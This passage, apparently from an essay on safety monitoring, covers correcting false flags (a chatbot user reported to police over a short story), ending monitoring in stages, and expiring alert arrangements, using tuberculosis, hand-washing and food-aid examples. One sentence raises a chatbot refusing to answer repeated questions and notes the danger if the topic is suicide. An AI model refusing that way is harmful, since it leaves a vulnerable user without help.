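The person also needs a way to get mistakes corrected. A tuberculosis patient can explain a red square to a nurse, who can change the record. A chatbot user whose short story led to a police report needs someone at the company who can read the story, tell the police about the mistake and remove any mark from his account. Appeals take staff time, and some dangerous people will lie, as Tatiana Tarasoff's killer may have done.

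### When monitoring ends

Tuberculosis patients return their pillboxes when treatment ends, but a school account or a chatbot has no natural stopping point. Some of Liu and Ishfaq's participants wanted chatbots to teach them to cope and then gradually help less. One compared this to taking the training wheels off a bicycle. Another thought a chatbot should stop answering if she kept asking the same question, but refusing to answer could be dangerous if the question were about suicide.

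Stopping monitoring abruptly can do harm, even if the monitoring was unwelcome. In the hospitals that removed their hand-washing badges, staff then washed their hands less than before they had the badges. This data did not come from a randomised comparison, but it is a reason to reduce monitoring in stages and check the effects.

In the food project in India, rations normally lasted six months, but patients who were still underweight by then, as over half were, could get them for up to six months more. An alert arrangement could follow this model and expire after six months unless the user renewed it. A user who was becoming more depressed might let it lapse, so the reminder should come well before the end date and include a question about how he is doing.
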